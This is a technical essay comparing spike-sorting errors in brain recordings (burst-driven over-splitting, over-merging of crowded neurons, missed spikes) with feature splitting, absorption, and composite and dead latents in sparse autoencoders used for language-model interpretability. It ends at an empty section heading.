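# Spike-sorting errors compared with feature splitting, absorption and dead or composite latents in sparse autoencoders

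## How spikes are assigned to neurons and activations to features

Spike sorting means working out which neuron fired each electrical pulse in a brain recording. A neuron at rest holds a voltage of around −70 millivolts across its membrane. When it fires, that voltage swings towards positive values and back within about a millisecond, and a nearby electrode outside the cell registers a brief pulse, the spike. The electrode picks up every neuron within range. *From End to End* (Bod, Rokai and colleagues, 2022), a review of recording and sorting methods, puts the range of a single wire at about 140 micrometres. The spikes of all the neurons in that range arrive on the same wire without labels. A spike sorter is software that separates them into units. A unit is a group of spikes that the sorter attributes to one neuron, though it may not match a real one.

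Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) meet a similar need in research on artificial neural networks. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. Each position in a list is an artificial neuron, and one neuron often represents more than one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. An SAE is a second, simpler network that learns to rebuild the activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each element of the dictionary is a latent, with a direction and an activation strength. Researchers hope that each latent matches a feature, a property the model represents, such as "this text is Korean".

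Spike sorters and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) both take a mixed signal and return a list of supposed sources, and their errors sound alike. Sorters split one neuron into several units or merge two neurons into one unit, and SAEs produce latents that seem too narrow or that combine several features. No published work appears to compare the two sets of errors in full, so the comparison here is original and based on how each method works.

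### From voltage to units

Neuropixels, a common silicon probe, records 384 channels at 30,000 samples a second, or about 90 gigabytes an hour, which is too much to sort by eye. *Opening the black box toward a modular approach to spike sorting* (Garcia, Halcrow and colleagues, 2026) divides the procedure that almost all current sorters follow into five steps.

The first step is preprocessing, which is mostly filtering. A filter removes voltage swings below roughly 300 to 500 cycles a second, which reflect the summed activity of many cells. Most sorters also subtract the median across channels to cancel interference common to the whole probe, and rescale the data so that noise on neighbouring channels is no longer correlated.

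The sorter next detects spikes by estimating the noise level and marking each point where the voltage crosses some multiple of it, commonly three to five standard deviations. It usually estimates the standard deviation as the median absolute voltage divided by 0.6745, which is correct for bell-curve noise. Spikes are large but rare, so they hardly change the median but would inflate a standard deviation calculated the ordinary way. One spike usually appears on several channels, so the sorter keeps only the strongest peak within a small radius and a short time window. Some sorters first slide typical spike shapes along the recording, which makes faint spikes easier to distinguish from noise.

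Around each peak the sorter then cuts out about two milliseconds of signal, or 60 samples per channel at the Neuropixels rate. Feature extraction compresses these. The standard tool is the singular value decomposition, which finds a handful of basic waveforms whose weighted sums reproduce the real ones well; Garcia and colleagues keep five weights per channel. (The word "feature" in this step means a measurement of a spike's shape and has nothing to do with the features of a language model.)

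Each spike is now a point in a space of moderate dimension. Spikes from one neuron should form a cloud, because their shape depends on the cell and its position relative to the electrodes. Clustering algorithms look for these clouds, and the average spike of a cloud across the channels becomes the unit's template. The sorter reports two units if one neuron's spikes vary enough to form two clouds, and it may report only one if two neurons produce nearly the same shape.

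The last step, template matching, fits the templates to the recording. In the simplest version, the sorter compares every template with the signal at every moment, takes the best fit, subtracts a scaled copy of that template, and repeats the search on what remains until nothing fits well enough. This method is called matching pursuit, and Kilosort, probably the most widely used sorter, runs a version of it. Two spikes that overlap in time add up to a shape that may resemble neither, and subtracting one can expose the other. The sorter reports the spike times found in this step, so it can still recover a spike that detection missed, provided the spike's neuron has a template.

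Template matching rests on a simple model of the recording, which Song, Flores and Ba (2018), in *Spike Sorting by Convolutional Dictionary Learning*, write in essentially this form:

y(t) = Σₖ Σᵢ aₖᵢ hₖ(t − tₖᵢ) + v(t)

Here y(t) is the voltage at time t, hₖ is the template of neuron k, tₖᵢ is the time of that neuron's i-th spike, aₖᵢ is the size of that spike, and v(t) is noise. The experimenter has y(t) and must find everything on the right-hand side. Without further constraints, the problem has no unique solution. It becomes solvable because neurons are silent most of the time, so only a few terms of the sum matter at any moment.

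### From activations to latents

The SAE equation has no time in it. For one activation vector x, taken at one token (a word or piece of a word), Bricken and colleagues use the decomposition

x = b + Σⱼ fⱼ(x) dⱼ + e(x)

where b is a constant vector, dⱼ is the direction of latent j with length one, fⱼ(x) is the strength with which the latent activates, and e(x) is the part that the SAE fails to rebuild. The strengths come from an encoder that makes a single pass over the input:

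fⱼ(x) = ReLU(wⱼ · (x − b) + cⱼ)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a latent's activation is zero unless the input has a large enough component along the latent's encoder direction wⱼ to overcome the offset cⱼ.

Training adjusts all of these numbers to reduce a loss. Writing x̂ for the rebuilt vector, the loss is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ(x)

The first term is the squared error. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the strengths of the active latents and is weighted by λ. This penalty keeps most latents at zero on most inputs. The directions must have length one because training could otherwise lengthen them and shrink the strengths, which would lower the penalty without making the code any sparser. Later designs control sparsity in other ways. For example, a TopK SAE keeps only the k strongest latents on each input, which fixes L0, the average number of latents active on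 one input.

Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. A dictionary far larger than the layer makes sense under the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. Some latents stopped activating during training, and the team periodically reset these dead latents towards inputs that the SAE reconstructed poorly.

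### Two versions of one problem

Both equations describe a signal as a weighted sum of dictionary elements plus an error, with nearly all the weights at zero. Fitting the dictionary and the weights jointly is an old problem in signal processing called sparse dictionary learning, and researchers in both fields say they are solving it.

In spike sorting, Song and colleagues look for the templates and spike trains that minimise the squared error, subject to a cap on the number of spikes in each stretch of recording. They call the problem convolutional because a template may begin at any sample, so the full dictionary contains every time-shifted copy of every template. Their algorithm alternates between finding spike times with the templates fixed and refitting the templates with the spike times fixed. In a simulation of three neurons, they started from corrupted templates at a distance of 0.4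 from the true ones, on a scale where 0 means the same shape. After 20 rounds, every template was within 0.01 of the truth. They also sorted a recording from a rat's hippocampus in which an electrode inside one neuron supplied the true spike times, and the method missed fewer than 2% of that neuron's spikes.

*Scalable Convolutional Dictionary Learning with Constrained Recurrent Sparse Auto-encoders* (Tolooshams, Dey and Ba, 2018) uses a sparse autoencoder to sort spikes. Its encoder runs about 200 rounds of a standard sparse-coding algorithm, and its decoder uses the same templates as the encoder. The network has 135 learned parameters, which make up three templates of 45 samples each. On simulated recordings of three neurons, it recovered the templates, almost perfectly in its best runs. Another autoencoder, with only three encoding rounds and a decoder that could differ from the encoder,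 did not recover them, even though its reconstruction error was small.

That failure shows that an autoencoder can rebuild a signal well from the wrong parts, so low reconstruction error alone doesn't prove that its dictionary is correct. The SAE of Bricken and colleagues has a shallow encoder and separate encoder and decoder weights, the two properties suspected of causing the rival's failure. However, we can't draw firm conclusions about a language model from three simulated neurons. A follow-up paper, *Deep Residual Autoencoders for Expectation Maximization-inspired Dictionary Learning* (Tolooshams, Dey and Ba, 2019), applied the method to real recordings from rats, where it learned realistic templates and found spike times 900 times faster than methods based on convex optimisation.

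Spike sorting and SAEs are linked partly through researchers who have worked on both neural data and SAEs. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, says his group was using SAEs on neural data before they became popular for explaining language models, and asks whether extracted components in general are really the true ones. Ba and Tolooshams also worked on *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025), which applies the spike sorters' algorithm to SAEs. It replaces the one-pass encoder with matching pursuit, which repeatedly chooses the direction that fits best, subtracts its contribution and searches the remainder. This is template matching without the time shifts. The paper makes this change because a single pass can guarantee recovery only when the directions in the dictionary are close to perpendicular, and real features may well be correlated. On images of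 handwritten digits, the resulting dictionary as a whole contained more overlapping elements than those of ordinary SAEs, but the elements picked for any one image overlapped less. A companion paper, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), uses the same encoder for features that nest inside one another.

Sorters face the same difficulty with similar dictionary elements. Song and colleagues' theoretical guarantee for their method requires clearly different templates, which they acknowledge is hard to satisfy because neighbouring neurons can have very similar spikes. Bricken and colleagues had a reason to avoid iterative encoders, which might be too strong and recover features that the language model itself cannot read. This concern doesn't apply to spike sorting, because whether a neuron fired does not depend on the algorithm used to detect the spike.

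### Where the resemblance stops

Experimenters can detect some spike-sorting errors from timing alone, without knowing the correct assignments. After a spike, a neuron has a refractory period of about a millisecond in which it cannot fire again. Two spikes half a millisecond apart in one unit are a sign that the unit includes noise or spikes from another neuron. SAEs lack this check because a latent can activate on two tokens in a row.

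Spike sorting and SAEs also differ in scale. A sorter has to separate at most tens of neurons near any one electrode, and each neuron's spikes reach only a few neighbouring channels. An SAE may have many thousands of latents in a space of a few hundred or a few thousand dimensions, where any direction can overlap with any other.

The two methods also build their dictionaries differently. In most spike sorters, a template is the average of a cluster. An SAE learns its directions through training with a sparsity penalty, and *A is for Absorption* (2024) attributes one of the errors discussed below to that penalty. Two errors that look identical in the output may therefore have unrelated causes, in which case there is no reason to expect a remedy for one to work on the other.

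The deepest difference is that neurons are cells, and an anatomist could in principle count those beside a probe, whereas features may be only a convenient way to describe a language model after the fact. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether a model is really composed of features, although they take the reappearance of similar features in different models as a hint that features are more than a convenient description. If there is no fact about how many features a model has, it is unclear what it would mean to split one.

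### Counting hits and misses

When the true spike times are available, scoring a sorter is mostly bookkeeping. SpikeInterface's *Comparison module*, part of a widely used open-source toolkit, counts a sorted spike as correct if it falls within 0.4 milliseconds of a true one. For each pairing of a neuron with a unit this yields true positives (TP, spikes in both), false positives (FP, spikes in the unit that the neuron did not fire) and false negatives (FN, spikes of the neuron that the unit lacks). Three scores follow:

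- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of the unit's spikes that are correct
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of the neuron's spikes that the unit catches
- accuracy = TP / (TP + FP + FN), also called the agreement score

Magland, Jun and colleagues (2020) point out in *SpikeForest, reproducible web-facing ground-truth validation of automated neural spike sorters* that low precision can create correlations between unrelated neurons. Low recall makes neurons look less active than they are. Both measures apply unchanged to latents if someone can list the inputs on which a feature is truly present.

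SpikeInterface also classifies the units. A well-detected unit has an accuracy above 0.8. An over-merged unit has an agreement of at least 0.2 with more than one neuron. A redundant unit has an agreement of at least 0.2 with a neuron but is not that neuron's best match, which happens when the sorter has split the neuron or reported it twice. A false positive unit agrees poorly with every neuron.

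Suppose a neuron fires 1,000 spikes, and the sorter finds all of them but puts 700 in one unit and 300 in another.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | In neither unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes of the neuron (1,000) | 700 | 300 | 0 |
| Spikes from elsewhere | 0 | 0 | – |
| Precision | 1.00 | 1.00 | |
| Recall | 0.70 | 0.30 | |
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.30 | |

Precision is perfect in both columns, so checking only whether each unit is pure would miss the split, which shows up in recall. Unit 2 counts as redundant. Unit 1 is the neuron's best match but scores below 0.8, so it isn't well detected, and it fits none of the other categories.

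The labels also depend on how unevenly the spikes are split. If the split had been 850 to 150, unit 1 would count as well detected and unit 2, with an agreement of 0.15, would count as a false positive even though all its spikes are genuine. A merge lowers precision instead of recall. If one unit held all the spikes of two neurons that fired 1,000 times each, its recall would be 1.00 and its precision 0.50 for each neuron.

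### Where the true answers come from

Ground truth, independent knowledge of the correct answer, comes in three main forms. In a paired recording, a second electrode in or against one neuron logs that neuron's spikes directly while the probe records it along with its neighbours. Paired recordings are the most trustworthy form and the scarcest. *Efficient and reproducible pipelines for spike sorting large-scale electrophysiology data* puts the total at no more than a few dozen neurons, while the database compiled by Magland and colleagues has 174 paired recordings, with one known neuron in each, out of roughly 35,000 known units. Nearly all the rest come from simulations, in which every spike is known because a program generated it. Magland and colleagues suspect that simulations do not yet reproduce the firing and noise of real tissue, because most sorters had lower precision than recall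 on paired recordings but often the reverse on simulated ones. To make hybrid data, the third form, the experimenter adds spikes with known shapes and times to a real recording, which keeps its natural noise and its drift (the movement of the probe relative to the tissue). Only a few spikes can be added at a time, since too many would change the recording.

### The pairings

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) gives set-based definitions that help match SAE terms to spike-sorting terms. In feature splitting, several narrower latents in a larger SAE together activate on roughly the same inputs as one broad latent in a small SAE, with almost no overlap between the narrower latents' inputs. The table of 700 and 300 spikes has the same form. In feature absorption, a general latent fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover. For example,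 a latent for words that start with S may not activate on "short" because a latent for that word activates instead. A composite latent mixes features that tend to occur together, and a dead latent never or almost never activates. Each row below gives a hypothesis to test and the most obvious reason to doubt it.

| Spike sorting | Sparse autoencoder | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Over-splitting: one neuron's spikes end up in two or more units | Feature splitting | A neuron is a single cell; a broad latent may not correspond to any single thing |
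| Missed spikes: a unit lacks spikes that its neuron fired, because they overlapped with others or went to another unit | Feature absorption | Absorption comes from the sparsity penalty, and clustering has none |
| Over-merging: one unit holds the spikes of several neurons | Composite latent | Neurons merge when their spikes look alike; features merge when they occur together |
| A neuron without a unit | Dead latent | The neuron is real and missing from the output; a dead latent is an unused slot |
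| Probe drift | Latents that change between training runs or models | Drift alters the view of the same neurons; retraining builds a new dictionary |

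## Bursts that split one neuron into several units, 1996 to 2018

Many neurons fire some of their spikes in bursts, with spikes only a few milliseconds apart. The later spikes in a burst are often smaller and broader than the first. A sorter that models each neuron with a single spike shape may put the early spikes in one unit and the late ones in another, so bursting is a common cause of over-splitting.

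### Why burst spikes shrink

A spike starts when sodium channels in the neuron's membrane open and let positive charge flow in. The channels then shut and need time to recover. If the neuron fires again too soon, fewer channels are ready and the voltage inside rises more slowly. A nearby electrode measures roughly how fast that voltage rises rather than the voltage itself, so it records a smaller spike.

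Allen, Moore-Kochlacs and colleagues (2018), in *Automated in vivo patch-clamp evaluation of extracellular multielectrode array spike recording capability*, measured this process in a mouse neuron. Between the first and fourth spikes of its bursts, the rate at which the neuron's voltage rose fell from 97 to 31 millivolts per millisecond, and the spike recorded on the probe shrank from 345 to 100 microvolts (µV), a drop of about 70% in each.

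The change is regular enough to write down as a formula. Fee, Mitra and Kleinfeld (1996), in *Variability of Extracellular Spike Waveforms of Cortical Neurons*, recorded from the touch area of the cortex in awake rats, using pairs of fine wires. They compared each spike with the time since the previous one from the same unit. In about half the units, spikes that followed within 10 milliseconds differed in shape from those that followed after more than 100. They modelled the average shape V at a time τ after the previous spike as

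V(τ) = V_long − (V_long − V_short) e^(−τ/τ₀)

where V_long is the shape after a long rest, V_short is the shape after a very short one, and τ₀ sets the speed of recovery. For one unit τ₀ was 22 milliseconds. Once they had subtracted this predicted change, the variation that remained looked like ordinary bell-curve noise. Some units showed the effect without firing in bursts at all, so a sorter can meet it in any neuron that sometimes fires twice in quick succession.

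### Why two clusters fit better than one

In an invented example, a neuron always fires in pairs. The first spike of each pair peaks at 100 µV and the second at 60 µV, and noise adds a random error with a standard deviation of 10 µV. A single template averaged from all the spikes peaks at 80 µV, which is 20 µV from the true peak of each spike, or twice the standard deviation of the noise. Two templates, at 100 and 60 µV, leave only the noise as error.

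A clustering program that assumes a fixed spike shape plus noise can choose between one cluster and two by scoring each option, with lower scores being better. Each spike adds half its squared misfit divided by the noise variance. With two equally common clusters, each spike adds a further 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, because the score must also account for which cluster the spike came from. The program then adds a standard penalty for extra parameters.

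| Cost for 1,000 spikes | One template at 80 µV | Templates at 100 and 60 µV |
|---|---|---|
| Misfit | 2,500 | 500 |
| Choice of cluster | 0 | 693 |
| Extra parameters | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 2,500 | 1,200 |

Two clusters score much better than one, although there is only one neuron. More data won't correct the mistake, because the advantage grows in proportion to the number of spikes, while the penalty grows only with the logarithm of that number. Fitting the single cluster's width freely lowers its score to about 1,310, which is still worse than the score for two clusters.

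Real clusters have many dimensions and are much wider in some directions than in others. Fee and colleagues described each spike with 64 voltage samples and found that three or four directions held half the variation around the average. With equal noise in all directions, about 20 would have been needed to hold that much. They warned that sorters assuming equal noise were likely to split one unit into several.

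Template matching has the same problem. If the template stays fixed at 100 µV, subtracting it from a 60 µV spike leaves a 40 µV residual of the opposite sign, four times the noise. A sorter that can rescale its templates would scale this one by 0.6 and remove the error at the peak. But rescaling cannot correct for a broader spike, and it makes the neuron's late spikes easier to confuse with those of a neighbour whose spikes are always about 60 µV.

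An SAE does not need a second latent when only the size of a signal changes, because each latent has an adjustable strength. But each latent has only one direction, and a change in the signal's shape corresponds to a change in direction. Of the changes that occur during a burst, only the change in shape could therefore have a parallel in feature splitting.

### Nine people sort the same neurons

Fee and colleagues had no independent record of which neuron had fired, so they could not count sorting errors. In *Accuracy of Tetrode Spike Separation* (2000), Harris, Henze and colleagues obtained such a record by recording from inside a neuron with a glass pipette while a tetrode, a bundle of four wires, recorded from close by. They recorded 33 neurons in anaesthetised rats and selected six data sets from three of those neurons. The six data sets had enough spikes for reliable error counts and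 ranged from easy to hard to sort. Data sets 3 to 6 came from the same neuron under different conditions.

Nine people then sorted the spikes by hand. The software described each spike with 12 numbers, three for its shape on each wire. The sorters viewed two of these numbers at a time on a scatter plot and drew polygons around the clusters of points they saw. They could also check the spikes' waveforms and timing.

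Comparing the sorted spikes with the pipette recording revealed two kinds of error: wrongly included spikes (one minus precision) and missed spikes (one minus recall). The table gives the operators' averages beside the results of a semi-automatic method, in which a program proposed clusters and a person corrected them.

| Data set | Spike size | Operators: wrongly included | Operators: missed | Semi-automatic: wrongly included | Semi-automatic: missed |
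|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 µV | 10.8% | 16.7% | 8.0% | 5.9% |
| 2 | 76 µV | 9.2% | 11.5% | 0.2% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 117 µV | 0.7% | 7.6% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| 4 (bursting) | 68 µV | 11.7% | 16.2% | 1.4% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 71 µV | 0.8% | 17.5% | 0.2% | 4.0% |
| 6 | 59 µV | 4.4% | 21.9% | 4.3% | 7.5% |

Individual operators' error rates mostly fell between 0 and 30%, and operators who missed fewer spikes tended to include more that didn't belong. On data set 1, one operator missed 1.9% of the neuron's spikes, but 31.2% of the spikes in that operator's unit came from other sources. Another operator missed 26.7% and wrongly included 3.8%. Operators tended to be cautious or generous across several data sets, so two laboratories could get different firing rates from the same recording because different people had sorted it.

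Harris and colleagues calculated a "best ellipsoid error rate" to estimate how much better anyone could have done. Using the pipette recording to identify the neuron's spikes, they searched for the ellipsoid that best separated those spikes from the rest in the space of all 12 measurements. They repeated the search with different relative weights on the two errors to get a curve of the best available trade-offs. They fitted each ellipsoid on half the spikes and tested it on the other half. The curve is only an estimate of the optimum, because a boundary of another shape might do better.

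Every operator did worse than the best ellipsoid. Although the operators had three measurements per wire, their results resembled what the best ellipsoid could achieve with only one, probably because people could see only two dimensions at once. In the views an operator had used, the wrongly included spikes lay near the centre of the cloud and the missed ones near its edge, as expected. But when all 12 dimensions were considered together, the missed spikes were closer to the centre than the wrongly included ones in 46 of 48 sorting sessions, so swapping some of the included spikes for missed ones would have reduced both types of error.

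### What bursting did to the operators

For data set 4, Harris and colleagues injected brief pulses of current that made the neuron fire bursts at about 200 spikes a second. In a neuron that did not burst, background noise alone explained the shape of the cloud. The bursting neuron's cloud was much longer, because its spikes grew and shrank together on all four wires.

One operator treated a neuron's early and late spikes as coming from two different neurons. The resulting unit contained only 2.3% foreign spikes but missed 67.3% of the neuron's own. The earlier example of 700 and 300 spikes had the same pattern. Harris and colleagues left the operator's result out of their averages. Including it would raise the average share of missed spikes on data set 4 from 16% to about 23%.

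Bursting seems to have led some of the other operators to err in a different way, by including spikes that did not belong to the neuron. They wrongly included 11.7% on average during bursting, compared with 0.8% in data set 5, which came from the same neuron but had spikes of nearly equal size. A few operators account for most of that difference. One reached 43.4%, while three stayed below 2%. The long cloud plausibly stretched towards the smaller spikes of other neurons, so a boundary wide enough to hold the whole burst would also have captured some of those. It is hard to say how typical these figures are, because there was only one bursting data set and the experimenters triggered the bursts themselves.

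### Merging clusters by their refractory gap

The semi-automatic method used AutoClass, a general-purpose classifier. It allowed each cluster to be an ellipsoid of any proportions, but still divided the bursting neuron's spikes among three of its nine clusters. One held the larger, earlier spikes of each burst, and the other two held later ones. Merging the three by hand reduced the errors to 1.4% wrongly included and 5.9% missed.

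The evidence for merging two clusters came from the timing of their spikes. A cross-correlogram counts one cluster's spikes at each delay before and after every spike in the other. Two independent neurons can fire at any delay, even almost simultaneously, so the counts are roughly level. If both clusters contain spikes from the same neuron, its refractory period makes the counts drop to nearly zero around zero delay.

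Bursts add a second sign, a lopsided peak beside the gap. It appears when one cluster holds the early spikes and the other holds the late ones, because spikes in the late cluster tend to come a few milliseconds after those in the early cluster and seldom just before them. Harris and colleagues found both signs in AutoClass's three clusters.

*Automatic sorting of multiple unit neuronal signals* (Fee, Mitra and Kleinfeld, 1996), a companion to the same group's study of spike shapes, already used the strategy of dividing too finely and then merging. Its algorithm repeatedly split the spikes in two until it had far too many clusters, then merged clusters based on similarity of shape and on spike timing. In the 2000 study, a person decided which clusters to merge. Later programs such as SLAy automate that decision.

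AutoClass over-clustered all six data sets, and in data set 6 it also merged two units into one cluster. A person divided this cluster, which had two humps, and the flat cross-correlogram between the resulting units supported the division. Harris and colleagues report that the corrected program beat every operator on all six data sets, but that depends on how one weighs the errors. On data set 3, one operator's 1.4% and 1.3% add up to less than the program's 0.0% and 3.5%. The program's advantage was clear on the harder data sets.

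### When the gap misleads

An empty gap may mean only that there were too few spikes to fill it. Two independent clusters firing 2.5 times a second each would produce about 90 pairs of spikes within 2 milliseconds of each other in an hour, so finding none would be strong evidence for a merge. At 0.5 spikes a second each, in a ten-minute recording, chance would produce fewer than one pair, so an empty gap would be almost no evidence for a merge.

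A cross-correlogram may also have a gap when the two units are different neurons. Place cells in the hippocampus, for example, fire mainly when the animal is in a particular spot, so two that prefer different spots rarely fire at the same time. Detection software can create a gap too. Many detectors ignore the signal briefly after each spike to avoid counting it twice, so they would miss a second neuron's spike during that time. This period is 0.75 milliseconds in an example from *Quality Metrics to Accompany Spike Sorting of Extracellular Signals* (Hill, Mehta and Kleinfeld, 2011).

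A cross-correlogram can also be lopsided because one neuron directly excites another, so that the second tends to fire just after the first. According to Harris and colleagues, such a connection in the rat hippocampus produces a single narrow peak that an experimenter can distinguish from a split burst. A missing peak doesn't prove that two clusters are different neurons, because a neuron that never bursts can also be split into two clusters.

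Bursting can also hide a bad merge. Experimenters often check a unit by plotting the delays among its own spikes, a graph called an autocorrelogram, and looking for a gap in the middle. A bursting neuron produces tall peaks on both sides of the gap, which can make almost any count between them look like zero. The unit with 43.4% foreign spikes looked acceptable when judged this way.

Harris and colleagues showed the problem by simulating two bursting neurons with equal firing rates and combining their spikes into one unit. The refractory gap in the unit's autocorrelogram looked clean next to the burst peaks, but it was filled to about half the level at long delays. Two equal neurons should produce this result, because a spike can be followed by one from either neuron at long delays, but only by one from the other neuron within the refractory period. The long-delay level is therefore the right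 baseline for judging the gap.

### Using timing while sorting

The semi-automatic method used spike timing only after the program had formed its clusters. Delescluse and Pouzat (2005), in *Efficient spike-sorting of multi-state neurons using inter-spike intervals information*, built timing into the sorting itself. They recorded Purkinje cells, large neurons of the cerebellum, in brain slices from young rats. A drug made the cells burst, and some of their spikes shrank by half or more.

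Their model gives each neuron three hidden firing states, which produce short, medium and long intervals between spikes. After each spike, the neuron may stay in its current state or switch to another, with probabilities that the algorithm learns. The size of a spike depends on the interval t since the neuron's previous one:

A(t) = P (1 − δ e^(−λt))

P is the spike's full size at each recording site, δ is the largest possible loss, and λ is the rate of recovery. For one cell, δ was 0.617 and recovery had a time constant of 17 milliseconds. The formula then predicts that a spike will be 54% of full size 5 milliseconds after the previous one, and 97% after 50 milliseconds.

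The algorithm starts from a guess and improves it over many rounds. In each round, it goes through the spikes one at a time and randomly draws a neuron and a firing state for each, with odds that depend on how well the spike's size and timing fit each choice. It then redraws every neuron's parameters to suit the new assignments. Once the results settle, each spike goes to the neuron it belonged to most often in the final rounds. In the invented example above, a 60 µV spike would fit the bursting neuron well if it came shortly after a 100 µV spike, but after a long silence it would better fit a neighbouring neuron with smaller spikes.

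A glass pipette against one cell recorded its true spike times. In a 58-second recording, the probe detected 641 of that cell's spikes, and the new algorithm put 629 (98.1%) in one unit, along with eight spikes that were not from that cell. A standard mixture of Gaussians, which ignores timing, put 542 (84.5%) in one unit and the other 99 in a neighbouring unit. In three further recordings with a pipette, the new algorithm recovered more than 96% of the reference cells' bursts with less than 3% false positives. It also joined two completely separate clouds of large and small spikes into one unit without manual merging.

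These percentages leave out the spikes that the probe never detected. The reference cell fired 766 times in the 58 seconds, so the unit contained 82% of its spikes. Most of the loss came from the smallest spikes at the ends of bursts, which were below the detection threshold, so no method of assigning detected spikes could have recovered them.

The model failed on another cell, which fired bursts of three spikes. The algorithm kept the first two spikes of each burst together but assigned the third to a different unit, because the third spike had changed in both shape and size and the model allowed only for changes in size. Using three voltage samples per site instead of the peak alone did not help. Delescluse and Pouzat also had to choose the number of neurons themselves, and sorting less than a minute of recording from four sites took about 33 minutes.

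### Burst spikes that vanish below the threshold

A sorter can assign a spike to the wrong unit only if the spike crosses the detection threshold. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 µV and the threshold is five times that, or 50 µV, a 100 µV spike almost always crosses it. A 60 µV spike is only one standard deviation above the threshold, so noise would push about 16% of such spikes below it.

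Allen and colleagues built a robot to collect the paired recordings needed to measure this loss in living brains. It lowered a glass pipette towards a neuron beside a dense silicon probe. The probe's electrodes picked up a small voltage signal from the pipette, which showed how close the two were and helped to avoid collisions. The robot made 51 recordings in the visual cortex of 19 mice. Most of the mice were anaesthetised, unlike those in the 2026 recordings covered in the next section.

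The team analysed the 12 neurons with the largest spikes on the probe, whose spikes outside bursts all averaged more than 50 µV. They counted a spike as part of a burst if it came within 20 milliseconds of the one before, which left the first spike of each burst in the comparison group. For most of the analysis, they used only the electrode where each neuron's spikes were largest.

Detection thresholds in the surveyed studies ranged from two to six times the noise, so spikes within that range are at risk of being missed. In the neuron whose spikes fell from 345 to 100 µV, 27% of burst spikes were in this range, compared with 1% of other spikes. In another neuron, the figures were 46% and 2%. Some neurons did not show this difference. One had about 30% of both kinds of spike in the range, and another had no burst spikes there.

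Allen and colleagues also varied the detection threshold and plotted the share of true spikes caught against the number of false detections, up to the point where false detections equalled the neuron's total number of spikes. The area under this curve is 1 for perfect detection. Including burst spikes lowered the area by an average of 0.04 across the 12 neurons, a modest drop that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.043). These neurons had the largest spikes, so the result may not hold for neurons with smaller spikes.

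In layer 5, one of the deeper layers of the cortex, neurons' average burst spike was 34% wider than their other spikes, compared with 8% in layers 2 and 3. If a sorter loses more spikes from layer 5, an experimenter could mistake that loss for a real difference in activity between the layers.

Combining 64 electrodes improved detection overall, raising the average area by about 0.12 compared with one electrode. However, the team used the pipette's recording to work out how to combine the signals, and an ordinary sorter doesn't have that recording. They did not test whether extra electrodes narrow the detection gap between burst spikes and other spikes. They also used thresholds instead of running a complete sorter, so their results show how many burst spikes are at risk of being missed, but not how often a modern sorter splits a bursting neuron in two.

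## Merged neurons and missed overlapping spikes, 2001 to 2026

A split neuron still appears in the sorter's output, though as more than one unit. Over-merging, which puts several neurons' spikes into one unit, can remove a neuron from the output altogether. Spike overlap can make the sorter miss some of a neuron's spikes, because it may recognise only one of two nearly simultaneous spikes, or neither.

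### Too many neurons near one wire

A sorter merges two neurons when it can't tell their spikes apart, and a single wire picks up many neurons whose spikes are similar in height. *How many neurons can we see with current spike sorting algorithms?* (Pedreira, Martinez and colleagues, 2012) estimates how many. A spike's height falls roughly with the square of the neuron's distance from the wire. A neuron 50 micrometres away produces a spike of about 60 µV, near the smallest that a sorter can assign to a single neuron. At the density of the rat hippocampus, 300,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, more than 30 neurons would produce spikes of 60 to 70 µV, and about 10 would produce spikes of 100 to 110 µV. Noise easily blurs a difference of 10 µV, so the sorter also has to rely on spike shape.

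Small spikes are harder to tell apart by shape. Suppose two neurons' spikes differ at some moment by a fifth of their height, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10 µV. The difference is 40 µV for 200 µV spikes, or four times the noise, but only 12 µV for 60 µV spikes, or 1.2 times the noise.

Experimenters detect far fewer neurons than they would expect from the anatomy. Rey, Pedreira and Quian Quiroga (2015), in *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques*, estimate that about a hundred neurons lie within 50 micrometres of an electrode, yet single-wire recordings generally yield fewer than ten. Part of the shortfall may come from tissue damaged by inserting the wire and from neurons that hardly ever fire. Pedreira and colleagues wanted to know how much came from spike sorting.

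One study simulated 95 ten-minute recordings from a single wire, five for each number of neurons from 2 to 20. The spike shapes came from recordings in monkeys. Each neuron fired at random, at an average rate between 0.1 and 2 spikes a second, and another 20 neurons farther away added weak background spikes. Three experts sorted every recording with Wave_clus, a program that proposes clusters and lets the user adjust them. A neuron counted as found if one cluster held at least half of the neuron's spikes and at least half of the spikes in that cluster came from the neuron.

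| Neurons simulated | Average number found | Average number of clusters that failed the test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 6.5 | 0.4 |
| 12 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| 16 | 10.3 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 8.3 | 2.5 |

The number of neurons found levelled off at about 8 to 10, with similar limits for all three experts. KlustaKwik, a quite different program, gave very similar results. Most of the missing neurons had been merged into other neurons' clusters. In one recording with six neurons, an expert accepted a cluster that contained three of them. When the team sorted those three without the others, they separated correctly, so the difficulty came partly from the presence of the other neurons.

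Over-splitting was rare. On average, fewer than three clusters per recording failed the test at every level of crowding, and some of those may have been merges in which no neuron had a majority. But the simulation made splitting unlikely, because each neuron kept one spike shape and none fired in bursts. The low count is therefore weak evidence about how often sorters split neurons in real tissue. The simulation also kept all the spikes of these neurons at least 3 milliseconds apart, so overlaps did not contribute to the ceiling.

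Extra electrodes can separate some merged neurons. Pedreira and colleagues cite a recording from a 54-contact probe in which four neighbouring contacts yielded 8 units and all 54 yielded 10. Seven units were the same, and the eighth unit from the four contacts turned out to be three neurons.

### Rare neurons inside busy units

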